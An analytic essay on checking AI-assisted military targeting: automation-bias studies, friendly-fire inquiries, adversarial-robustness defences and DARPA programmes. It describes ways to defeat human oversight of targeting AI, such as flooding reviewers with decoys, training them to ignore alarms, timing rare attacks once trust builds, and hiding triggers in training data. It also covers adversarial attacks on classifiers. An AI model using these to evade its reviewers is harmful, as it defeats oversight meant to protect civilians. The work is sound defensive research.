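A second source is independent if whatever made the first one false would probably not have made the second one false too. Two reports by different authors are not independent if both authors used the same database. Two tracking websites are not independent if they use the same AIS feed.

To apply the test, a reviewer needs a record of who produced each claim, when, from what data, and whether software wrote any of it. If the report on the Chinese ship had been labeled "cargo identified by a chatbot, not compared with the manifest", someone would probably have questioned it before any aircraft took off. Such a record doesn't make a claim true, and people can ignore it, as commanders reportedly ignored the alerts about old data.

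A different type of sensor helps if it can detect a difference between a real target and a false one. Radar can show that there is no ship where an AIS report puts one. But radar would only have confirmed that the building in Minab existed, which nobody doubted. To find out what it was for, someone had to see who went in and out.

Catching false data that also reaches the person takes a fresh look at the site. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common in operations. Iranian officials put the strike at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, when the school was in session. A recent picture from a school morning might have shown children in the yard. Even without one, anyone who searched for the school's website could have found it.

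The reviewer should also give her own answer before she sees the machine's, because automation bias can sway her once she has seen it. Someone shown the 2018 image with no label might well have said it was a school, while someone told that it was a Guard facility could have taken the pitch for a place where recruits exercise. Similarly, an analyst who had read the manifest intelligence before asking the chatbot could have compared the chatbot's answer with it.

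The times below are rough estimates, and the last two columns are judgements about what each check could have done.

| Check | Time per target | Chinese ship | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read where the claim came from | Under a minute, if someone recorded it | Would probably have exposed the chatbot | Would have shown that the data was old |
| Use another type of sensor | Minutes to hours | Little help, since the cargo was out of sight | Little help from radar |
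| Take a fresh look | Minutes to days | Hard without boarding or asking the port | Would probably have shown a school |
| Ask a reviewer who hasn't seen the answer | 10 to 30 minutes | Good, if she had the original intelligence | Good, if she had a picture from 2018 or later |

Checking each target for thirty minutes is feasible even in a war that began with more than 1,000 strikes in a day. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which about 63 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. They could check buildings in the weeks before the war. The Minab site had been on American records for years, so the pace of strikes on the first day is a poor excuse for not checking it earlier.

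According to CNN's sources, analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. That order makes sense for preventing missed strikes, since launchers move, but much less sense for avoiding hitting civilians, because a building's use can change completely while its location stays the same.

Delay does much more harm when the target is moving. A truck doing 60 kilometres an hour is 30 kilometres away after half an hour. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers only seven and a half nautical miles in that time, so the officials who were about to board the Chinese ship could probably have waited. A crew facing an incoming missile has no time for any of these checks, so it must have its independent information before the attack.

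### More sources, more ways in

A good argument against adding more sources is that each one gives the enemy another place to plant false data. Each of Maven's 150 inputs is a possible way in, though they are not all independent sources, since several may repeat the same original report. If an enemy had a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting each input, the chance that at least one was corrupt would be about 14 per cent.

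The effect of false data depends on the rule for combining sources. Suppose the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting each of three sources, independently of the others. If any one source is enough to justify an attack, his chance of causing a wrong attack is about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if there were only one source. If all three must agree, that chance falls to about one in 8,000, because he has to corrupt them all. But he then has about a 14 per cent chance of blocking an attack on a real target, because corrupting one source is enough to do that.

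Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and to send anomalies to a person. This check would probably have helped in Minab, but it would also give an enemy a reason to list ammunition depots as schools. If every such listing cancelled a strike, the enemy could quickly protect all its forces with false listings. But if commanders learned to ignore the listings, the check would no longer protect real schools.

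When the evidence conflicts, someone should therefore check the target again, using a source the enemy is unlikely to have reached, before the attack goes ahead. This takes time, and sometimes the target gets away. Since the strike, Palantir has added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. However, the tool can only compare data it has access to. If nobody had connected the system that held the 2019 note, or brought in any other evidence of the school, the tool would not have flagged the Guard's old entry.

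## How often do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A tool that flags an inconsistency helps only if someone acts on the flag, and before the Minab strike commanders reportedly set such alerts aside. The value of a human check depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of the machine's mistakes that she stops. Most experiments that bear on this rate tested civilians at a computer. Accident inquiries show what trained crews did under pressure, but mostly in cases that ended badly.

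Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. This bias takes two forms. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a flour truck because the screen labels it "military". In an *error of omission*, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and reject a machine's correct advice.

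### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; published in a journal in 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

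In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They sometimes described the adviser as extensively tested and sometimes as still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answer an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People with a perfect practice score changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every practice round wrong.

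None of these figures measures how often people catch the machine's mistakes. People who change their answers after good advice have corrected a mistake, and those who keep their answers may have been wrong from the start. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to follow an adviser that the researchers described as extensively tested, although its advice was right only about half the time.

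The study also can't show how a trained crew would behave. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect a difference between the public and the junior military staff who would do this job, but they did not test this. An operator who has studied aircraft for months should recognise them better than someone who learned the task minutes ago. She has colleagues to ask and knows that people may die if she is wrong.

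Her machine is also right far more often than the adviser in the experiment, which could make her less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had also attended university. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

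When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, and the civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The paper's lower figures of 3.9 and 9 per cent are shares of all the trials counted, including those where the advice was right.

It would be easy to conclude that the cadets caught nearly 92 per cent of the AI's mistakes. But some of those who didn't switch had already made the same mistake themselves. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were just as good, 100 pieces of wrong advice would have led to roughly these results:

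| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 77 | 52 |
| Then switched to the wrong answer | 8 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 69 | 34 |
| Wrong at the end | 31 | 66 |

The real results were probably worse, because practice had no time limit. In this estimate, most of the cadets' wrong answers come from poor recognition rather than deference to the machine. A reviewer who can't tell the two kinds of aircraft apart gives little protection, even if she is sceptical of AI.

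The paper's finding on algorithm aversion is harder to use. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the trials counted, which for the cadets was 229 of 516. The advice was right in only about half of the trials, so this figure would mean that the cadets rejected nearly all the correct advice they received. More likely, in most of the 229 trials the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

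Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, though they say they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets had passed a demanding selection process. Within the combined sample, people who knew more about AI were not significantly better at resisting wrong advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI explain the difference.

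Participants could change their answer only after receiving advice, so neither experiment measured errors of omission, such as when the software misses a truck and nobody looks for it. Experience may not do much to prevent these errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

### Few studies of people under attack

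The wrong advice in both aircraft experiments was random, whereas an enemy chooses mistakes that people are likely to miss. Very little research covers mistakes chosen this way. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human topics such as trust or decision-making.

They narrowed the list with keywords and software before checking papers by hand, so they may have missed some. The nine papers may also not all be experiments on people. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be about 1 per cent of the field.

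Research on machine teammates that an enemy has taken over often uses simulated people. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulated a surveillance mission with ground robots, an AI program and a human analyst, any of which an enemy could compromise. The command centre planted tasks to which it already knew the answers. For example, it gave the analyst known images and replaced her if her answers made her seem unreliable. The paper gives the success rate for missions under heavy attack as about 80 per cent in one passage and 60 per cent in another.

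Both figures describe a simulation that represents the analyst's judgement as a set of probabilities, so they can't show whether a real operator would become suspicious of a compromised drone, or how long she would take.

### Four warnings that people had to judge

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query to identify the aircraft but got no reply. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. They had no data link to their headquarters, which might have known about the Tornado.

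The Patriot battery's software made the first mistake and the crew accepted it. But the inquiry also criticised the broad criteria for classifying missiles, the crew's training and the way commanders had set up the battery to work alone. In April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recordings showed that the crew had data indicating the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a descending fighter. The US Navy's inquiry found that the captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

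Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The recordings support only the claim that the altitude and code were correct. The system was also partly at fault if, as Jatho and Kroll say, it had assigned the airliner's old tracking number to a distant fighter.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at an early-warning centre in September 1983 when satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Within minutes he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false warning. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from his later interviews,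 not from a published inquiry.

The most recent case involves a ship with far better equipment. In December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

The cruiser's crew shot down the jet after mistaking it for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had tagged both jets as "unknown" and that people on board believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed for about three hours earlier that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the system that identifies friendly aircraft was not working either,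 and that the sailors on watch did not know this. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed.

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they found wrong given all the information available to him. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and for failing to spot warning signs or voice concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The press accounts do not report how long the captain had to decide.

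| Case | Who or what erred | What could have exposed the error | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The software, then the crew; also training and procedures | Contact with headquarters | About 1 minute |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew, perhaps misled by a reused number | The altitude on their own screens | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Petrov, 1983 | The satellite system | Ground radar, and the small number of missiles | Minutes |
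| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain and crew, with faulty equipment | Flight plans, radio calls and friendly tracks | Not in the press accounts |

Four famous cases can't provide a catch rate, because there is usually no inquiry or news story when an operator rejects a false target. But the cases do show that more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. The Vincennes crew had better data than the Patriot crew and more than three times as long to decide, but still made the wrong decision.

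The crews of the Patriot battery and the Gettysburg received no electronic reply identifying the aircraft as friendly. An enemy missile sends no such reply, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. An enemy could deliberately cause the same confusion by jamming the identification signals. An alert crew would need to know that the system was down to avoid treating a missing reply as evidence of an enemy.

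Petrov also had less to lose by waiting. A crew that thinks a missile is heading for it might reasonably fire even when it has serious doubts. If *W* is the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft and *M* is the harm from letting a real missile hit, firing does less expected harm when:

*chance that it is a missile > W ÷ (W + M)*

A captain who considers a hit on his ship 20 times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet should fire if the chance that the contact is a missile is above about 5 per cent. He could think clearly and still shoot at something that was probably a friend. Reminding him to be sceptical of the machine would do little good. He needs information that can lower that chance to below 5 per cent, which he might get by radioing the aircraft.

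The Gettysburg's mistake also shows how hard it can be to stop an attack that has begun. A military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly tracks where the missile was supposed to be, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute.

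### From 86 seconds to 29 minutes

The aircraft experiments gave people up to ten seconds. Staff who plan air strikes usually have longer, but it is hard to tell how much longer from the number of strikes. According to Homeland Security Newswire, US Central Command claimed to have hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, the same rate as over the first four days. A single team handling every target would have had only that long for each.

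With parallel teams, the average is longer:

*average time per target = number of teams × 86 seconds*

The average is about 29 minutes with 20 teams and nearly two and a half hours with 100. The claim does not include the number of teams, so it is consistent with either a glance or a thorough investigation.

Even with the right number of teams, it would be impossible to calculate how long people spent on a target, because staff can review buildings months before a war, and a target may sit in a team's queue for 29 minutes but get 20 seconds of attention. An average also leaves out differences between targets. A reviewer might reasonably spend an hour on an apartment block and a few seconds on a warship at sea.

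Staff numbers are more informative. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If 20 people each worked eight hours on 1,000 targets, they would have 9.6 minutes of staff time per target to cover everything, including finding it, choosing a weapon and estimating the harm to civilians. With 2,000 people, it would be 16 hours. Software can speed up much of that work, but not checks such as phoning someone who knows the building.

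### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most specific public claim about review times concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected fighters. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The magazine also reported that officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

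The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with Israel. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say in a footnote that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. But the two explanations are compatible, because a commander can accept a low level of confidence and also allow very short reviews. Without records of how long analysts had each file open, outsiders can't tell how common 20-second reviews were.

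If the officer's account is accurate, the length of the check was only part of the problem. Checking that a target is a man catches the error when the machine has marked a woman, but not when it has marked the wrong man, such as someone who shares a fighter's name or now uses a fighter's old phone. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on that check and still approve a wrong attack. To catch the mistake, she would need to ask what connects this man to an armed group and whether that evidence could also fit someone else.

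### Attacks on the reviewer

An enemy who knows that a person checks the targets can try to make the checking harder. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats human oversight in general as something attackers can target, including by bribing or threatening the people who do it. Easier methods need no contact with the reviewer.

An enemy can overload the reviewers with decoys. Suppose six reviewers handle 60 possible targets an hour, which gives them six minutes for each. The enemy then puts out heaters under canvas, and the software flags 300 possible targets an hour, leaving 72 seconds for each. The reviewers may recognise every heater, but they no longer have time to phone an observer about a truck that is really carrying flour. Even a poor decoy can therefore cause a wrong attack somewhere else. The commander can prevent this by limiting how many targets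 the team approves in an hour and letting the rest go, though some of those will be real targets.

False alarms work more slowly. Suppose software warns reviewers about doubtful targets, and 10 of its 20 warnings in a week are justified. The enemy then learns what triggers a warning and causes 180 more that are unjustified. Now only 5 per cent of the warnings are justified, and a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 95 per cent of the time. She will probably dismiss the ten justified ones too, and she may keep ignoring warnings after the enemy stops.

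The enemy can also exploit an operator's trust in a reliable machine. Fan and colleagues point out that frequent attacks on an AI system tend to be self-defeating, because users notice the errors and stop relying on it. An attacker does better to let the system perform well until people check it less, and then cause one serious error. In their simulation, more frequent attacks were not always more effective, and well-timed attacks had a greater effect with fewer changes. They did not test this on real users.

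An attacker could hide a trigger in a classifier's training data, and the West Point results suggest that good operator training might not protect against it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That extra trust is sensible when the tests are sound, but a classifier with a hidden trigger could pass every test without deserving it.

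The attacker can also choose a busy moment. Fan and colleagues cite research showing that people under tight deadlines tend to follow the AI, even when the stakes are high. If a navy's reviewers check slow aircraft carefully but rely on the software during a missile attack, an enemy could launch a few missiles just as an airliner passes. Jamming the radio adds to the pressure because the crew can't call the airliner and has less time to identify it another way.

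### What helps people catch more

Training appears to help, but the evidence doesn't show which kind. In the nine-country study, people with little confidence in their own judgement used AI advice correctly about half the time if they knew little about AI, and nearly 70 per cent of the time if they knew a lot. The study compared people with different levels of knowledge rather than teaching them a course, a weakness that also applies to the cadets' lower error rate.

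Training on the machine's failures is more promising than general lessons about AI. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people stay more alert when they have seen a machine's accuracy vary. An instructor could show people who review a truck classifier's output the combine harvesters and decoys that the classifier labelled "military" with a high score. The crew of the Gettysburg needed slightly different training, in noticing that a system had stopped working. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group, according to The War Zone.

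The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on fixing the combat system's software. Officials described both to reporters but gave no figures on whether crews now identify aircraft better.

A commander can measure catch rates by planting known false targets among the real ones, much as Wan and colleagues did in their simulation. Airports do this with luggage scanners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted targets, their estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Narrowing that to five points takes roughly 250 planted targets. The planted targets must never reach a weapon. The test measures only how well people spot tricks the testers have thought of, but it still gives a catch rate, which a count of approvals does not.

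Asking reviewers to judge before they see the machine's answer also has some support. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations of the machine's answer can make misplaced trust more likely.

In both aircraft experiments, people had to answer before seeing any advice, and many still gave up a right answer. On the rough figures above, about one in nine cadets and about one in three civilians who started with the right answer switched after wrong advice. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so the results can't show how much worse people would have done without answering first. The method also requires a reviewer who can do the task unaided, because someone who can't read a radar image can only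 guess at a first answer.

The power to refuse is the least tested of these measures. In the experiments, participants could reject the advice without penalty, and they had no commander waiting or quota to meet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes the Gettysburg investigation and lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes. In the Navy, forceful backup means that junior sailors speak up when they think a superior is about to make a mistake.

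Letting any crew member stop an attack would make this easier, but it would also let one mistaken sailor stop the ship's defence. A commander could let anyone halt a strike on a building, where an hour's delay usually matters little, but require a named officer to decide within seconds when a missile seems to be coming. People would also have to believe that refusing won't harm their careers. Petrov said his superiors praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm.

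## Can technical defences take the place of the human check?

An army cannot count on every operator to spot a false alarm the way Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. It could instead spend its money on making its software so hard to fool, and its signals so hard to jam or fake, that a human check would only add delay.

### When a check stops being worth its cost

The case for better engineering does not need a perfect machine. A reviewer prevents some wrong attacks but also rejects some real targets, so her check does more good than harm only if:

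*f × c × W > (1 − f) × r × M*

- *f* is the share of the machine's nominations that are false, and *c* is the share of those that she catches.
- *r* is the share of real targets that she wrongly rejects.
- *W* is the harm from a wrong attack, and *M* is the harm from losing a real target.

The earlier reviewer with an independent source catches 80 per cent of false targets and rejects 5 per cent of real ones. If a wrong attack is five times as bad as losing a real target, her check is worth having when *f*, the share of nominations that are false, is above about 1.2 per cent. For the reviewer who sees only the corrupted feed and catches 20 per cent of false targets, the threshold is nearly 5 per cent. If technical defences push *f* below a reviewer's threshold, that reviewer's check does net harm.

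Software has other advantages. Engineers can test it on 100,000 pictures overnight and correct a weakness in every drone at once. It can compare several sensors in a fraction of a second, and it still works when jamming has cut the drone off from its pilot. Speed is another advantage. An American officer told CBS News (2026) that a targeting decision in an exercise in Morocco took three minutes, compared with perhaps two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved that target, but the officer said that systems able to fire without human approval already exist.

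All this depends on keeping *f* low while an enemy is trying to raise it.

### Training on attacks

Engineers can attack their own classifier while they build it. In *adversarial training*, they take each training picture *x* and search for the small change *δ* that most increases the loss *L*, the measure of error. They then adjust the classifier's settings *θ* to reduce that error. The aim is to find:

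*the θ that minimises the average, over all pictures, of max L(x + δ)*

The maximum is taken over every change within a set limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps per picture to search for the worst change, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

Their best model ranks first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers. The main test uses small pictures in ten categories, such as trucks, ships and frogs, and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to eight of 255 brightness steps. A harder version has 100 categories.

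| Model | Ordinary pictures labelled correctly | Attacked pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ten categories, no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Ten categories, best defence | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 100 categories, best defence | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Raising accuracy from zero to almost 74 per cent is an achievement, but the best model still gets about a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong. The true error rate could be higher, because a score reflects only the attacks that people have tried. The second-placed model scored 75.28 per cent against the standard set of attacks, but 73.10 per cent against a different one.

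Bartoldson and colleagues predict that bigger models and more training data will bring slow gains that level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level with their methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips, though better methods might need far less computing time.

The defence also makes classifiers worse at ordinary pictures. The gap in the table is only about one point, but the undefended model there is weak. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones and found that the best undefended model scores 99.5 per cent on the ten-category test. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, 30 defended models averaged 73.12 per cent on ordinary pictures, about 8.5 points below undefended models of the same design.

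The defence would reduce accuracy even on days when nobody attacks the classifier. In the earlier example of a road with 980 civilian trucks and 20 military ones, suppose accuracy falls from 98 to 94 per cent. The classifier would then wrongly flag about 59 civilian trucks instead of 20, and about three-quarters of the trucks it labels "military" would be civilian.

Training can work well against printed patterns. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a test in which patches on car roofs cut an undefended detector's average confidence from 0.83 to 0.01. After special training, the detector's confidence on patched cars was 0.75, though motion blur, which is common in drone video, reduced that to 0.59. The trained detector was also less confident than the undefended one on blurred cars without a patch, at 0.65 compared with 0.92.

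An enemy who knows how a defence works can design an attack to get around it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that such attackers could substantially bypass many defences, though a few resisted them. In a simulation in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), two programs designed to detect suspicious patches removed noisy patterns perfectly but missed a mosaic that resembled camouflage.

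### A guarantee for small changes

Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee, which holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. RobustBench cites work by Cohen and colleagues from 2019 as an example. Their method, *randomised smoothing*, makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. No change smaller than a certain size can then alter the result:

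*R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))*

- *R* is the radius, the largest change that the guarantee covers.
- *σ* (sigma) is the strength of the noise.
- *pA* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and *pB* is the share that get the runner-up. In practice, engineers use cautious estimates of both.
- *Φ⁻¹* turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For 0.9 it gives 1.28, and for 0.1 it gives −1.28.

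With *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. To find the size of a change, square the change to each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. For a picture with 10,000 pixels and brightness from 0 to 1, that gives:

| Change to the picture | Size | Covered by a radius of 0.64? |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.006 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Every pixel by 0.03, as in the earlier flour truck example | 3 | No |
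| A roof pattern that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each | 5 | No |

Stronger noise increases the radius if the votes stay the same, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. If doubling *σ* to 1 split the vote 60 to 40, the radius would shrink to about 0.25. The method is also slow, because a classifier that needs a hundredth of a second per picture would take ten seconds to process 1,000 copies one at a time.

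The guarantee does not protect against a canvas decoy, because the picture is an accurate, unaltered photograph of a fake truck. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies get the label "military truck", the method guarantees that every picture within 0.64 of this one will get the same wrong label, which makes the error more stable.

Other guarantees have greatly lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. A 2020 model on RobustBench is provably protected on 32.24 per cent of the test pictures, but it labels only 44.73 per cent correctly without an attack. Later methods may do better.

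### More sensors, and an alarm for unfamiliar objects

A canvas and wood decoy with a heater may fool a camera and a thermal sensor, but it does not reflect radar like several tonnes of steel. Combining sensors forces the enemy to add metal reflectors and make all the false signals agree, which makes a decoy harder to build but not impossible. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says prospective attackers in a test programme will have to consider several sensors at once, such as a drone's colour and thermal cameras.

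Machines can also check their detections against each other's. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) presents a method for estimating how far to trust each machine in a group. The method separated false reports from genuine ones better than a rival method under every attack tested. This helps when an enemy has taken over one drone, but not when ten uncompromised drones all photograph the same decoy.

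Engineers can add an alarm for objects unlike anything in the training data. A classifier reduces each picture to a list of numbers before assigning a label, and the alarm goes off if that list is too far from those of the training pictures. If a classifier has no category for combine harvesters, the alarm could stop it from labelling one a truck. The alarm has to tolerate normal variation among familiar objects. If engineers set it so that 95 per cent of familiar trucks pass, 50 of every 1,000 will set it off.

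A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs will probably miss a good decoy, because the decoy's builders copied something familiar. It will probably also miss a hidden trigger if the enemy planted enough examples of it in the training data. In the earlier example of the poisoned collection, trucks with blue water tanks are familiar because they appeared in the training data, but with the wrong label.

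### Signals that are hard to fake or drown out

An authenticated navigation signal carries a code that, like a signature, only the satellite's operator can produce. A receiver that checks the code can reject a position from an ordinary spoofer, but the enemy can still record the real signals and rebroadcast them. A receiver that accepts the recording will calculate the position of the enemy's recording antenna instead of its own, although a good clock on the drone may reveal the delay. Authentication does not protect against jamming or, as in Minab, an outdated target list.

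An anti-jamming antenna combines several small antennas. The receiver can cancel a signal from one direction by adjusting how it adds the antennas' signals. Four small antennas can typically block up to three jammers this way.

Suppose such an antenna weakens a jammer's signal 1,000 times. The signal from the one-watt jammer in the earlier example, 10 kilometres away, would then be about 8 times as strong as the satellite signal instead of 8,000 times. The drone could fly to within roughly 300 metres of the jammer, about 32 times closer (√1,000), before the jamming became as bad as it was at 10 kilometres without the antenna.

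The same technique can protect the pilot's commands. When a drone flies straight at a truck that has a jammer beside it, the jammer is ahead of the drone and the pilot is behind, so the antenna can block the jammer's signal and still receive the pilot's. The enemy can respond by using more jammers than the antenna can block, or by placing one behind the drone, in line with the pilot.

Another option is to navigate without satellites. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA RACER Program Nears End After Army Autonomy Tests* reports that in late 2025 US Army units demonstrated self-driving vehicles in places without GPS. Such vehicles rely more on their own sensors, which the enemy can try to fool.

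These defences protect the human check more than they replace it. A good antenna, like the cable on a fibre-optic drone, can keep the pilot in control for the last kilometre.

### What GARD and SABER have shown

Two DARPA programmes were meant to find out how well defences work. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), sought protection against broad categories of attack because defences tend to work only against particular ones, according to DARPA's programme page, *GARD*. Its researchers produced a toolbox for attacking and defending classifiers, a collection of pictures of physical adversarial patches, and a test platform called Armory.

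In March 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the tools and that the programme was winding down. No final scores appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how often the defences work. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that one GARD evaluation digitally added its adversarial patches to pictures, which leaves out how light and weather affect a real object.

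The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests complete systems by attacking them. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, although an enemy can also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data and the links between them. Adversarial training protects only the model.

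In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) planned two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. In the first, testers compare the vehicle's average speed with and without an attack. If it drives at 20 kilometres an hour normally and 12 under attack, it keeps 60 per cent of its performance. The drone exercise is more relevant to targeting. The attackers use electronic warfare to cut off the human operator, then feed the drone's software false data to redirect it. Adding autonomy as a defence against jamming makes this second attack possible.

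DARPA's SABER programme has not yet published results that answer the question. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year contract in May. DARPA's official programme page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as largely unknown and says nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. This should worry both sides, because it leaves open whether either the attacks or the defences work.

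### Referring doubtful targets to a person

Instead of having a person check every target or none, software can send a person only the doubtful ones. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff designed a controller to do this at the US Army War College, which they describe in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They expect thousands of targets a day in a major war, and a long queue if analysts must inspect each one again.

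For each target, the controller takes the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, both as numbers from 0 to 100. The commander sets his tolerance with a dial, which he might turn down in a city and up when the enemy is about to overrun his troops.

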